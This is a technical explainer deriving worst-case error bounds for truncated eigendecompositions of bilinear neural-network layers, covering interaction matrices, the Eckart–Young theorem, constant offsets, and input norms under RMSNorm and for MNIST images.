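# Error bounds for truncated eigendecompositions of bilinear layers

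## What is a bilinear layer, and what does truncating its eigendecomposition do?

A bilinear layer is a neural network component that applies two linear maps to its input, multiplies the results entry by entry, and sends the products through a third linear map. It can replace the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which holds about two thirds of the parameters in a transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. Bilinear layers interest interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a network computes its outputs, because the layers' algebra is simple. Each output is a quadratic form, meaning a sum of products of pairs of input entries with fixed coefficients. Those coefficients form a symmetric matrix, which eigendecomposition splits into eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue that measures its strength.

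Keeping only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues gives a much shorter description of the output. The discarded eigenvalues bound the error of this description for every input of a given length, including untested inputs. Whether the description is useful depends on the trained weights, because a few eigenvectors can closely approximate the full computation only if the eigenvalues shrink quickly.

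### From a gated unit to a quadratic form

An ordinary MLP layer computes D σ(Lx), where x is the input vector, L and D are weight matrices, and σ is a nonlinear activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative entries with zero. A gated linear unit (GLU) has a second input matrix R and computes D(σ(Lx) ⊙ (Rx)), where ⊙ is the entry-by-entry product. Removing σ leaves the bilinear layer:

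D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)).

Each entry of the product (Lx) ⊙ (Rx) is one hidden neuron. Some versions add bias terms, which fit into the same formula if the input has an extra entry fixed at 1.

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, writes the hidden activations of any MLP as m(x) ⊙ (Wx), where W is a linear map and the vector m(x) scales each element of Wx. With ReLU, m(x) consists of zeros and ones, and in general we can only find out which by running the layer on x. Explaining the layer through m(x) is therefore circular, because it presupposes the nonlinear computation being explained. A bilinear layer has no activation function, so m(x) is just Lx, a linear function that can be read off the weights.

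To get a single number out of the layer, choose an output direction u, which is a vector in the layer's output space, and take the component of the output along it. In an image classifier u might be the direction that raises the score of the digit 3. Write lₕ and rₕ for the rows of L and R that feed hidden neuron h, and cₕ for the h-th entry of Dᵀu, the strength with which that neuron contributes to u. The output along u is then

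Σₕ cₕ (lₕ·x)(rₕ·x) = xᵀMx, with M = Σₕ cₕ lₕrₕᵀ.

In general M is not symmetric, but only its symmetric part affects the output. Any square matrix splits into ½(M + Mᵀ), which is symmetric, and A = ½(M − Mᵀ), which changes sign under transposition. The number xᵀAx equals its own transpose, xᵀAᵀx, and this is −xᵀAx. A number equal to its own negative is zero. So A drops out for every x, and what remains is the interaction matrix

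Q = ½ Σₕ cₕ (lₕrₕᵀ + rₕlₕᵀ),

for which the output along u is xᵀQx. The entry of Q in row i and column j records how strongly input entries i and j act together on this output.

Symmetrising also removes an ambiguity, because many changes to the weights, such as swapping L and R, change M without changing the layer's output. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque et al., 2026) points out that two bilinear layers with different L and R but equal symmetric parts compute the same quadratic polynomial. The converse also holds. If f(x) = xᵀQx and eᵢ is the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, then Qᵢⱼ = ½[f(eᵢ + eⱼ) − f(eᵢ) − f(eⱼ)], so the function determines every entry of Q. Results about Q therefore apply to every choice of weights that computes the same function.

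### Eigenvectors and truncation

By the spectral theorem, every real symmetric d × d matrix has d real eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d and d eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d of length one at right angles to each other, with

Q = Σᵢ λᵢ vᵢvᵢᵀ.

Putting this into the quadratic form gives

xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢ·x)².

To compute the output along u, we project the input onto each eigenvector, square the projection, multiply by the eigenvalue, and add up the results. Each term involves only one eigenvector, so its contribution can be computed separately. Terms with positive eigenvalues can only increase the output, and terms with negative eigenvalues can only decrease it. Because the projection is squared, flipping the sign of an eigenvector v, or of the input's projection onto it, doesn't change its contribution.

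Nothing is lost so far. The sum over all d terms is the layer's output along u, rewritten in a better set of coordinates. The approximation comes with truncation. Order the eigenvalues by magnitude, ignoring sign, and keep the first k:

Qₖ = Σᵢ≤ₖ λᵢ vᵢvᵢᵀ.

The non-zero eigenvalues of the residual matrix, Eₖ = Q − Qₖ, are the discarded ones. On an input x, the true output minus the truncated output is xᵀEₖx = Σᵢ>ₖ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)². Qₖ is as close to Q as any symmetric matrix of rank k can be, in both the operator norm (the largest eigenvalue magnitude of the difference) and the Frobenius norm (the root of the sum of its squared entries). Neither norm depends on which inputs actually occur.

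With 512 input entries, Q has 131,328 independent coefficients, while ten eigenvectors and their eigenvalues take only 5,130 numbers. That count covers one output rather than the whole layer, because a different u gives a different Q with its own eigenvectors.

### What one hidden neuron contributes

Take a single hidden neuron with input weights l and r, both non-zero, and leave its output strength c aside for a moment. Its matrix is ½(lrᵀ + rlᵀ). This matrix sends every vector into the plane that l and r span, so at most two of its eigenvalues differ from zero. To find them, scale both weight vectors to length one, a = l/‖l‖ and b = r/‖r‖, and try the sum and the difference. Multiplying out,

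(abᵀ + baᵀ)(a + b) = (a·b + 1)(a + b),

(abᵀ + baᵀ)(a − b) = (a·b − 1)(a − b).

Both are eigenvectors. Restoring the factor ½‖l‖‖r‖ gives the eigenvalues

(l·r ± ‖l‖‖r‖)/2.

Since |l·r| never exceeds ‖l‖‖r‖, a neuron contributes one positive and one negative eigenvalue unless l and r lie along the same line. In that case one of the eigenvalues is zero, and the neuron computes a plain square, up to sign and scale. If l and r have length one and meet at 60 degrees, the eigenvalues are +0.75 and −0.25. At right angles they are +0.5 and −0.5. Two random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so before training a typical neuron's two eigenvalues are nearly equal in magnitude. The strength c multiplies both eigenvalues, and a negative c swaps their signs.

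Arefin, Heidari and colleagues (2026), in *CP-MLPs*, a study of how many neurons different kinds of MLP layer need for a given task, reach the same structure through the identity

(l·x)(r·x) = ¼((l + r)·x)² − ¼((l − r)·x)².

A neuron is a difference of two squares. (The two directions in this identity are the neuron's eigenvectors only if l and r have equal length, which is why the derivation above rescales them first.)

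The eigenvalues of a whole layer's Q are not simply the pooled eigenvalues of its neurons, because the neurons' directions overlap and partly reinforce or cancel each other. But the number of neurons still limits how many eigenvalues of each sign Q can have. Arefin and colleagues prove that the smallest number of neurons that can produce a symmetric matrix with n₊ positive and n₋ negative eigenvalues is the larger of n₊ and n₋. To see why fewer neurons cannot suffice, suppose m neurons produce Q. Each supplies one positive and one negative square, so Q = AAᵀ − BBᵀ, where A and B have m columns each. If x is orthogonal to every column of A, then xᵀQx cannot be positive. If Q had more than m positive eigenvalues, the span of their eigenvectors would contain a nonzero x orthogonal to every column of A. But xᵀQx is positive for every nonzero x in that span, which is a contradiction. The same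 argument with B shows that Q has at most m negative eigenvalues.

For the other direction, they pair eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues with those with negative ones. A positive part λqqᵀ and a negative part −μppᵀ combine into one neuron with weights √λ q + √μ p and √λ q − √μ p, and each unpaired eigenvector gets its own neuron. They also checked the neuron count by fitting layers to quadratic targets with eight inputs. The error fell to machine precision at the predicted width but stayed near the variance of the target with one neuron fewer.

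The small language model discussed below has 512 input entries and 2,048 hidden neurons per layer. By the theorem, 512 neurons are enough to produce any symmetric 512 × 512 matrix, so the architecture does not restrict the spectrum of a single output. If the eigenvalues of a trained layer decay, the decay must come from the weights learned in training.

### The product of two features

The smallest interesting case has two inputs and one neuron, with l = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1), so that the output is x₁x₂. If each input is 1 when some feature is present and 0 when it is absent, this is a logical AND: the output is 1 only when both features are there. The interaction matrix has zeros on its diagonal and ½ in the two other places. Its eigenvalues are +½, with eigenvector (1, 1)/√2, and −½, with eigenvector (1, −1)/√2. In full,

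x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

Truncating to one eigenvector means dropping one of the two squares, and the tie in magnitude gives no reason to prefer either.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | True output | Positive term only | Negative term only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | ¼ | −¼ |
| (0, 1) | 0 | ¼ | −¼ |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 1 | −1 |

With the positive term alone, one feature produces a quarter of the response to both. A threshold could still recover the AND on the first four rows, but not on the last, where a single feature at double strength gives the same output as the two together. With the negative term alone, the response to (1, 1) is zero. The second eigenvector's term cancels the first's when only one feature is present, so a description that omits it turns an interaction between two features into something either feature can trigger alone. Pearce,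 Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a pair of large opposite eigenvalues of this kind in a trained language model, in a computation that combines negation with sentiment.

### Where the idea came from

*Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (2016), by Yann Dauphin and three co-authors, tested bilinear layers as a variant of the GLU and credited them to a 2007 paper by Andriy Mnih and Geoffrey Hinton. Sharkey brought them into interpretability in a 2023 note, showing that the whole layer can be expressed with linear operations and a third-order tensor (a three-way array of numbers, here holding one interaction matrix for each output). He was motivated partly by safety. If networks represent far more features than they have neurons, listing every feature may be infeasible, but he hoped it might still be possible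 to understand the smaller set of ingredients from which a layer builds them. He called this part of the note speculative.

A year later, the workshop paper *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) introduced the eigendecomposition. Working with small image classifiers, it fixed an output direction, diagonalised the resulting matrix, and kept only the top k terms of the sum. Sharkey and José Oramas joined them for a fuller study, published at ICLR in 2025. The approach remains niche. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026), a survey from August 2026, counts only a handful of interpretability works that focus on this kind of multiplicative structure.

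### What the architecture costs

An analysis that works only on bilinear layers would be of little use if those layers made poor models, and early results were mixed. In the 2016 experiments, on a corpus of a billion words, a network with bilinear layers reached a perplexity of 61 (perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better). A purely linear network reached 115, while the GLU's perplexity was 20 points lower than the bilinear network's.

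In transformers the gap is much smaller. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) trained models to fill in missing stretches of text, and cut the hidden width of the gated layers by a third so that all models had the same parameter count and used the same amount of computation. The bilinear model reached a log-perplexity of 1.648, better than ReLU at 1.677 and slightly worse than SwiGLU at 1.636. SwiGLU, which many current open models use, is a GLU variant with a smooth activation function.

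Pearce and colleagues repeated the comparison on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, using a six-layer transformer with roughly 30 million parameters. After equal numbers of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 for the bilinear model and 1.321 for the SwiGLU model. The SwiGLU model needed 6% fewer passes to match the bilinear model's final loss. But the bilinear layer takes less compute to run, and at equal training time the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. They also converted TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually making its activation function linear during further training on 400 million tokens. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained further without the change, and the gap was still closing.

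More recent work extends the replacement to attention, the component that moves information between positions in a text. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe a form of attention that multiplies two linear attention patterns instead of using softmax. Citing earlier experiments, they state that transformers with both changes perform comparably to standard ones on language tasks. All these models are small by 2026 standards, so their near parity with standard models may not hold at the frontier, but it is enough to make the bilinear layer a realistic object of study.

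### Why a bound from the weights

The usual way to check a simplified description of a network is to run both on a sample of data and compare their outputs. This check can fail badly on inputs unlike the sample. For example, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a house-number classifier to label any image with a small black diamond in the corner as a 9. Comparing outputs on clean images missed this behaviour, because no clean image triggers it. A similarity measure that they computed from the weights alone detected it.

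Truncation carries the same risk, because a discarded eigenvector may hardly affect the output on the test set but dominate it on some input outside that set. A guarantee for every input has to come from the weights. Pearce and colleagues suggest that one could "plausibly prove bounds on a layer's outputs" by quantifying the residual weights, the ones that a simplified description leaves out, but they don't derive a bound. For a single output, the derivation takes only a few lines, since the error on an input x is exactly xᵀEₖx.

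## How large can the error on one output be when the input has length one?

For an input x of length one, the error xᵀEₖx is at most |λₖ₊₁| in magnitude, where λₖ₊₁ is the discarded eigenvalue with the largest magnitude. At least one such input reaches this bound.

Suppose a layer has six inputs and the interaction matrix for one of its outputs has eigenvalues 5, −3, 0.5, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.2. Truncation with k = 2 keeps the two largest in magnitude, 5 and −3, and discards the other four. On inputs of length one, the true output ranges from −3 to 5, and the truncated output differs from it by at most 0.5.

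### The exact worst case

Write wᵢ = (vᵢ·x)² for the weight that the input places on eigenvector i. No weight is negative. The eigenvectors have length one and meet at right angles, so by Pythagoras the d weights add up to ‖x‖² = 1. The error is

xᵀEₖx = Σᵢ>ₖ λᵢwᵢ,

and the weights in this sum total at most one, since the kept eigenvectors may take a share. Therefore

|xᵀEₖx| ≤ Σᵢ>ₖ |λᵢ|wᵢ ≤ |λₖ₊₁| Σᵢ>ₖ wᵢ ≤ |λₖ₊₁|.

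The middle step replaces every discarded magnitude with the largest one. No smaller bound can hold for all inputs of length one. The input x = vₖ₊₁ has weight one on eigenvector k + 1 and zero on all the others, so its error is exactly λₖ₊₁.

In the example, the worst input is v₃, where the true output is 0.5 and the truncated output is 0. The relative error has no upper bound. For instance, an input with weight 0.074 on v₁ and 0.926 on v₄ has a true output of zero, because 5 × 0.074 and −0.4 × 0.926 cancel, but its truncated output is 0.37.

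The same argument gives more if we keep track of signs. With at least one eigenvector kept, the error always lies in the interval

[min(0, λ₋), max(0, λ₊)],

where λ₋ and λ₊ are the lowest and highest discarded eigenvalues. Every value in the interval occurs for some input. In the example the interval is [−0.4, 0.5]: the true output is at most 0.4 below the truncated one and at most 0.5 above it. This matters for a threshold. If the truncated output exceeds 0.4, the true output must be positive, whereas the unsigned bound would require 0.5. If all the discarded eigenvalues are positive, the truncated output never overshoots.

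The interval shrinks further for an input with some weight on the kept eigenvectors. Let s be the total of that weight, which anyone with the truncated description can compute. The weights on the discarded eigenvectors sum to 1 − s, so the error lies in the interval above multiplied by 1 − s. An input with 90% of its weight on v₁ and v₂ has an error between −0.04 and 0.05.

The bound also determines how many eigenvectors a given accuracy requires. Keeping every eigenvector whose eigenvalue exceeds ε in magnitude guarantees an error of at most ε on every input of length one. In the example, this means keeping four eigenvectors for ε = 0.3.

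### Two looser bounds

Two other measures of the residual matrix also bound the error. One is its Frobenius norm, the root of the sum of the squared discarded eigenvalues. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|Σᵢ>ₖ λᵢwᵢ| ≤ √(Σᵢ>ₖ λᵢ²) · √(Σᵢ>ₖ wᵢ²) ≤ ‖Eₖ‖_F,

since weights between zero and one that total at most one have squares that total at most one. The other is the discarded eigenvalue mass, Σᵢ>ₖ |λᵢ|, which follows at once from the fact that no single weight exceeds one.

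In the example, the squares add up to 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.54, so the Frobenius norm is 0.73. The mass is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.4. Both are valid bounds on the error, but neither is sharp, because the error never exceeds 0.5.

If m of the discarded eigenvalues are non-zero, the bounds always stand in the order

|λₖ₊₁| ≤ ‖Eₖ‖_F ≤ Σᵢ>ₖ |λᵢ| ≤ m|λₖ₊₁|,

and the Frobenius norm is at most √m |λₖ₊₁|. Faber, Liesen and Tichý (2025), in *Matrix best approximation in the spectral norm*, note that the operator norm and the nuclear norm of a non-zero matrix agree only if its rank is one. For a truncation, this means that the mass is exact only if a single non-zero eigenvalue remains to discard. It is still close to the truth when the discarded eigenvalues fall quickly. If each is half the size of the one before, the mass is less than 2|λₖ₊₁| and the Frobenius norm less than 1.16|λₖ₊₁|.

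The Frobenius norm and the discarded mass overestimate the worst-case error most when the discarded eigenvalues all have the same magnitude. Suppose that an interaction matrix of size 512 keeps ten eigenvectors and that the 502 discarded eigenvalues all have magnitude 0.1. The worst-case error is 0.1, but the Frobenius norm is 2.24 and the mass is 50.2, which is too large by a factor of 502. Anyone who judged this truncation by its discarded mass would reject a good approximation.

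The mass overestimates the error because it counts every discarded eigenvector at full weight simultaneously, which no input of length one can do. Faber and colleagues prove that the nuclear norm of a matrix F is the largest value of trace(FᵀA) over all matrices A of operator norm one. The error on x is trace(Eₖxxᵀ), which is the case F = Eₖ and A = xxᵀ. But the A that attains the mass is the sum of ±vᵢvᵢᵀ over all discarded eigenvectors, with signs that match the eigenvalues, whereas xxᵀ has rank one. If the discarded eigenvalues are all positive, the sum of the m discarded eigenvectors is an input whose error equals the mass, but its length is √m.

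One reason to use the mass anyway is that some assumptions about spectra limit the discarded share of a total. *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) assumes that the discarded singular values make up at most a fraction η of the sum of all the singular values, and bounds the largest of them by their sum. (For a symmetric matrix, the singular values are the eigenvalue magnitudes.) The paper also gives a bound that needs no assumption about decay. The k + 1 largest magnitudes are each at least |λₖ₊₁|, so |λₖ₊₁| is at most the sum of all the magnitudes divided by k + 1. In the example this gives 9.4/3 ≈ 3.1, which is much looser than 0.5.

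There is a better practical reason to use the Frobenius norm, which can be computed without the discarded eigenvalues. The sum of the squared entries of Q equals the sum of its squared eigenvalues, so subtracting the squares of the kept eigenvalues gives ‖Eₖ‖_F². Here that is 34.54 − 34 = 0.54. The Frobenius norm is also more informative about the error on random inputs, which rarely put all their weight on one eigenvector. For the worst case, though, the exact bound requires only one eigenvalue beyond those already kept, while the mass in general requires all of them. If the spectrum is available, there is no reason to report the mass as the worst-case error of one output.

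Papers also report discarded energy, which is easy to confuse with discarded mass. *Geometric and Spectral Alignment for Deep Neural Network II* (2026) defines the discarded spectral energy of a weight matrix as the sum of the squared discarded singular values, which is the square of the residual's Frobenius norm. The square root of this energy bounds the error, but the energy itself does not. For instance, dividing every eigenvalue in the example by ten lowers the energy to 0.0054, well below the new worst-case error of 0.05. Percentages of energy can also make a truncation look more accurate than it is. The two kept eigenvectors hold 98.4% of the energy, yet the worst-case error is 10% of the largest output.

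### Why no other form of rank k does better

Truncation uses the eigenvectors of Q, but a description could use any k directions with any k coefficients. No such choice improves on truncation, because by the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem no matrix of rank at most k is closer to Q than Qₖ. *Beyond Low Rank* (Yeon and Anitescu, 2025) states the theorem for the operator norm and the Frobenius norm. Leon Mirsky extended the result in 1960 to every norm that rotations leave unchanged, which includes the nuclear norm, so the same truncation minimises all three bounds. Pearce and colleagues call the top eigenvectors the best low-rank approximation without naming a norm, and their claim holds in all three.

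For the worst case the proof is short. Let B be any symmetric matrix of rank at most k. The vectors that B sends to zero form a space of dimension at least d − k, and v₁, …, vₖ₊₁ span a space of dimension k + 1. The dimensions add up to more than d, so the two spaces share a vector x of length one. For this x,

‖(Q − B)x‖ = ‖Qx‖ = √(Σᵢ≤ₖ₊₁ λᵢ²wᵢ) ≥ |λₖ₊₁|.

Because Q − B is symmetric and stretches the length-one vector x by a factor of at least |λₖ₊₁|, it has an eigenvalue at least that large in magnitude. If v is a corresponding eigenvector of length one, then vᵀQv and vᵀBv differ by at least |λₖ₊₁|. The error at x itself can be smaller, since xᵀQx can be zero even when Qx is not if the λᵢ have mixed signs.

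*When is a matrix unitary or Hermitian plus low rank?* (Del Corso, Poloni and colleagues, 2018) uses an inequality of Hermann Weyl's that gives the same result in one line. If σⱼ denotes the j-th largest singular value, then σₖ₊₁(Q) ≤ σ₁(Q − B) + σₖ₊₁(B), and the last term is zero because B has rank at most k.

Yeon and Anitescu add that the best approximation is unique if σₖ is strictly larger than σₖ₊₁. This is true for the Frobenius norm but not always for the operator norm. In the example, changing the kept eigenvalue from 5 to 5.3 creates an error of −0.3 along v₁, but the worst-case error is still 0.5. So a description can have a small worst-case error and still have the wrong coefficients.

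The theorem also depends on measuring a description's length by its number of squares, (vᵢ·x)². Counting neurons instead changes the answer, because k neurons can hold k positive and k negative eigenvalues. Arefin and colleagues give this neuron count, which Del Corso and colleagues had already proved in matrix form. With k neurons, the best choice is to keep the k largest positive eigenvalues and the k most negative ones. In the example, one neuron is enough for 5 and −3, which leaves an error of 0.5. A second neuron adds 0.5 and −0.4, which reduces the error to 0.3, and a third reproduces the output exactly.

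### Adding a constant

There is a way around the theorem on inputs of length one. The identity matrix I has full rank, so no truncation to a few eigenvectors can come close to it. Yet xᵀ(cI)x = c‖x‖², which on these inputs is just the number c. A description that adds a constant to its k squares costs one extra number and can have a smaller worst-case error than the theorem allows for k squares alone. It has the form

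c + Σ (λᵢ − c)(vᵢ·x)²,

where the sum runs over the kept eigenvectors. Along a kept eigenvector the constant and the adjusted coefficient add up to λᵢ, so the error there is zero. Along a discarded one the error is λᵢ − c. The worst case is the largest of these gaps, and the best c is the midpoint between the highest and lowest discarded eigenvalues. The error is then half their range.

*Novel Limited Memory Quasi-Newton Methods Based On Optimal Matrix Approximation* (Berglund and Johansson, 2024) solves this problem for a different purpose, storing matrices of second derivatives compactly in numerical optimisation. The procedure sorts the eigenvalues by signed value rather than magnitude, finds the run of d − k consecutive eigenvalues with the smallest range, and replaces every eigenvalue in that run with the midpoint of the range. It keeps the eigenvalues outside the run, at either end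 of the sorted list.

The sorted eigenvalues in the example are 5, 0.5, 0.3, −0.2, −0.4 and −3. The three runs of four consecutive values have ranges 5.2, 0.9 and 3.3. The middle run has the smallest range, so the kept eigenvalues are again 5 and −3. The constant is 0.05, and the worst-case error falls from 0.5 to 0.45.

Weyl's inequality, applied to signed eigenvalues, shows that this is the best possible. Suppose that X = cI + B, where B has p positive and q negative eigenvalues and p + q ≤ k, and let δ be the operator norm of Q − X. When the eigenvalues of Q are sorted from highest to lowest, the (p + 1)th is at most c + δ and the (d − q)th is at least c − δ. These are the first and last of at least d − k consecutive eigenvalues, and they differ by at most 2δ, so δ is at least half the smallest range.

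When k = 0, the description consists only of the constant. *On the Stampfli point of some operators and matrices* (Quartz and Spitkovsky, 2020) studies the best constant for general operators. Stampfli showed in 1970 that this constant is unique. For a symmetric matrix, it is the midpoint between the smallest and largest eigenvalues. In the example, the midpoint is 1 and gives an error of 4, while always outputting zero gives an error of 5.

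Adding a constant to the approximation can change which eigenvectors are best to keep. Suppose the eigenvalues are 5, 4.9, 4.8, 4.7 and 0.1, and k = 1. Plain truncation keeps the eigenvector with eigenvalue 5 and has a worst-case error of 4.9. With a constant of 4.85, the best eigenvector to keep is the one with eigenvalue 0.1, and the worst-case error falls to 0.15. The output is nearly the same on every input of length one except those with a large component along that eigenvector, which plain truncation discards.

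The product of two features is another case where the constant helps. Its eigenvalues are +½ and −½, so truncation to one eigenvector leaves a worst-case error of ½, as large as the output ever gets. If x₁ and x₂ are the only inputs, then on inputs of length one

x₁x₂ = ½(x₁ + x₂)² − ½,

and one square with a constant is exact. If the layer has further inputs that this output ignores, they contribute zero eigenvalues. The discarded eigenvalues then run from −½ to 0, and the best constant, −¼, reduces the error to ¼.

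How much centring reduces the error depends on the signs of the discarded eigenvalues. If they run from −a to b, with a and b both positive, plain truncation has an error of max(a, b) and centring has an error of (a + b)/2. Centring therefore reduces the error by half the difference between a and b, which is zero when a = b. If all the discarded eigenvalues have the same sign, centring at least halves the error. In the table, the retained eigenvalues are always 5 and −3, and the four discarded eigenvalues vary.

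| Discarded eigenvalues | Worst-case error | Frobenius norm | Mass | Error with a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, −0.4, 0.3, −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.4 | 0.45 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.4 | 0.15 |
| 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

None of the three norms depends on the signs of the discarded eigenvalues, so the first two rows agree until the last column. It is natural to expect the symmetric case in a bilinear layer, at least for the part of the spectrum that training has not shaped, because a neuron with random weights contributes a positive and a negative eigenvalue of almost the same size, and the bulk of a random symmetric matrix's spectrum is symmetric about zero. Centring would then help little. If the discarded eigenvalues were instead clearly skewed to one side of zero,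 part of the tail would act as a constant offset, which needs no eigenvectors.

The best constant for the worst case is usually not the best one for the Frobenius norm. Berglund and Johansson show that the Frobenius norm calls for the mean of the discarded eigenvalues, which depends on all of them, while the midpoint depends only on the two extremes. For a tail of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 the midpoint is 0.3 and the worst-case error 0.2. The mean is 0.2, and using it raises the worst-case error to 0.3. (In the six-eigenvalue example the two constants happen to coincide at 0.05.)

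A more flexible correction adds a diagonal matrix instead of a multiple of the identity, so each squared input entry gets its own coefficient. Yeon and Anitescu prove that if Q has no negative eigenvalues, subtracting the diagonal of the residual matrix lowers the worst-case error unless that error is already zero. The correction takes d numbers, about as many as one more eigenvector, so it is useful mainly when the tail is flat and another eigenvector would hardly help.

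Their proof uses only the fact that the residual has no negative eigenvalues, and the guarantee fails when the eigenvalues have mixed signs. For example, the 3×3 residual matrix with ⅓ on the diagonal and −⅔ everywhere else has eigenvalues 1, 1 and −1. Removing its diagonal changes them to ⅔, ⅔ and −4/3, which raises the worst-case error from 1 to 4/3.

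## What does the bound become on the inputs a real layer receives?

The worst-case error grows with the square of the input's length. If x has length r, write it as r times a vector x̂ of length one. Each of the two copies of x in the quadratic form contributes a factor of r, so

xᵀEₖx = r² · x̂ᵀEₖx̂.

For inputs of length r, the error is therefore at most r²|λₖ₊₁|, and the input rvₖ₊₁ reaches this bound. The bound also holds for every shorter input. In the six-eigenvalue example, keeping two eigenvectors leaves an error of at most 0.5 for inputs of length 1 and at most 50 for inputs of length 10.

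Unless the truncation is exact, the error has no finite bound over all inputs, because it grows without limit as the input moves farther along vₖ₊₁. A guarantee for "every input" therefore needs a maximum input norm r, which has to come from the architecture or the data.

### Inputs after RMSNorm

In most current transformers the architecture sets r, because a normalisation step rescales the vector that enters each layer. The usual choice is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced as a cheaper form of an earlier method, LayerNorm. It divides a vector h by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain:

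RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h/RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √(Σᵢhᵢ²/d) = ‖h‖/√d.

Before the gains are applied, the normalized vector has length √d whatever the length of h. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the vector slightly shorter, so the bound still holds. With r² = d, the bound becomes d|λₖ₊₁|. For d = 512, the width of Pearce and colleagues' small language model, the bound is 25.6 when |λₖ₊₁| = 0.05.

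Normalising to length one instead would remove the factor d, but Zhang and Sennrich found that it worked badly. In a recurrent translation network, it lowered the translation score from 21.7 without normalisation to 20.7, while RMSNorm raised the score to 22.4. They also proposed a variant that estimates the root mean square from only the first few per cent of the entries. This saves computation but removes the guarantee, since the other entries can be arbitrarily large, so the normalised vector can have any length.

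The gains change the shape of the set of possible inputs. Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, prove that the output z of RMSNorm always lies on the ellipsoid zᵀΓ⁻²z = d, where Γ is the diagonal matrix of gains. To get back to a sphere, write z = Γx with ‖x‖ = √d. Then

zᵀQz = xᵀ(ΓQΓ)x,

and the matrix to decompose is ΓQΓ, not Q. In terms of the weights, this means replacing L with LΓ and R with RΓ. The software library documented in *Bilinear* has a function for this step, called "fold", which multiplies a given matrix into both input matrices.

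The gains have to be folded into Q before truncation, because folding can change which eigenvectors matter most. Suppose Q is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.5, and the gains are 1 and 2. The folded matrix has entries 1 and 2, so the order reverses. Truncating Q to one eigenvector discards the second direction and gives a worst-case error of 4, while truncating the folded matrix to one eigenvector gives 2. Someone who has only the eigenvalues of Q can still use the bound d·γ²|λₖ₊₁|, where γ is the largest gain in magnitude, but a single large gain can make it very loose.

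LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries before rescaling, which confines x to the vectors whose entries sum to zero, and adds a learned bias vector β after the gains. Kan and colleagues show that LayerNorm's outputs lie on an ellipsoid centred at β instead of the origin. The projection that removes the mean can be folded into the matrix in the same way as the gains, but β can't, because it adds a linear term and a constant to the bilinear layer's output.

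The value of r should be taken from the vectors after normalisation, not before it. Many transformers normalise the input of each component but not its output, so the running sum that passes from layer to layer can become very large. For this design, assuming training with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), Kan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average size of the final entries that grows exponentially with depth. If RMSNorm is applied just before the bilinear layer, none of that growth reaches the layer.

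### The length of an image

In image classifiers without normalisation, r depends on the data. Pearce and colleagues trained theirs on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, and state that "the norm of an average digit is about 0.3". This can't be the length of the image vector if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do. A length of 0.3 would make r² equal to 0.09 and the errors tiny.

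The forum post *MNIST mean and std* gives the mean and standard deviation of the training pixels on this scale as 0.1307 and 0.3081. The mean square is the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation, about 0.112, and its root is 0.33. An image has 784 pixels, so its average squared length is 784 × 0.112 ≈ 88, for a root-mean-square length of about 9.4. The "norm" of 0.3 is therefore almost certainly a per-pixel figure, either the root mean square or the standard deviation. Using it as r would make the bound too small by a factor of several hundred.

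Pearce and colleagues' reports about noise fit this reading. They describe a digit with added noise of norm 1 as heavily distorted but still discernible, but noise of length 1 would change each pixel by only about 0.04 and would hardly show. Their noise settings are hard to compare because they give a norm of 0.5 in one place and a standard deviation of 0.15 in another. The two agree if 0.5 means 0.5 times the images' standard deviation. Their earlier workshop paper sets the noise this way, at 0.33 times the standard deviation of the input.

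In Pearce and colleagues' classifier, a linear embedding W maps the 784 pixels to 512 numbers before the bilinear layer, so 9.4 is not the length of the layer's input. The published eigenvalues are for this 512-dimensional space. A bound over images needs the eigenvalues of WᵀQW, a 784 × 784 matrix that acts directly on pixels. Multiplying a published eigenvalue by 88 would be wrong unless W preserved lengths.

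If the largest discarded eigenvalue of the folded matrix is 0.05, the error on images of length 9.4 is at most 4.4. The longest possible image is entirely white and has length 28, so to cover every possible image, the bound must rise to 39.2. This is usually pessimistic, because the worst input of a given length is a multiple of vₖ₊₁, which isn't an image if it has both positive and negative entries, since pixel values cannot be negative. Many training pipelines standardise the pixels to mean zero and standard deviation one, which makes the root-mean-square length exactly 28 and allows negative entries. The bound must use whichever scale the model was trained on.

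### Biases

A bilinear layer with biases computes D((Lx + b) ⊙ (Rx + b′)). Multiplying out the product gives

(Lx) ⊙ (Rx) + b′ ⊙ (Lx) + b ⊙ (Rx) + b ⊙ b′,

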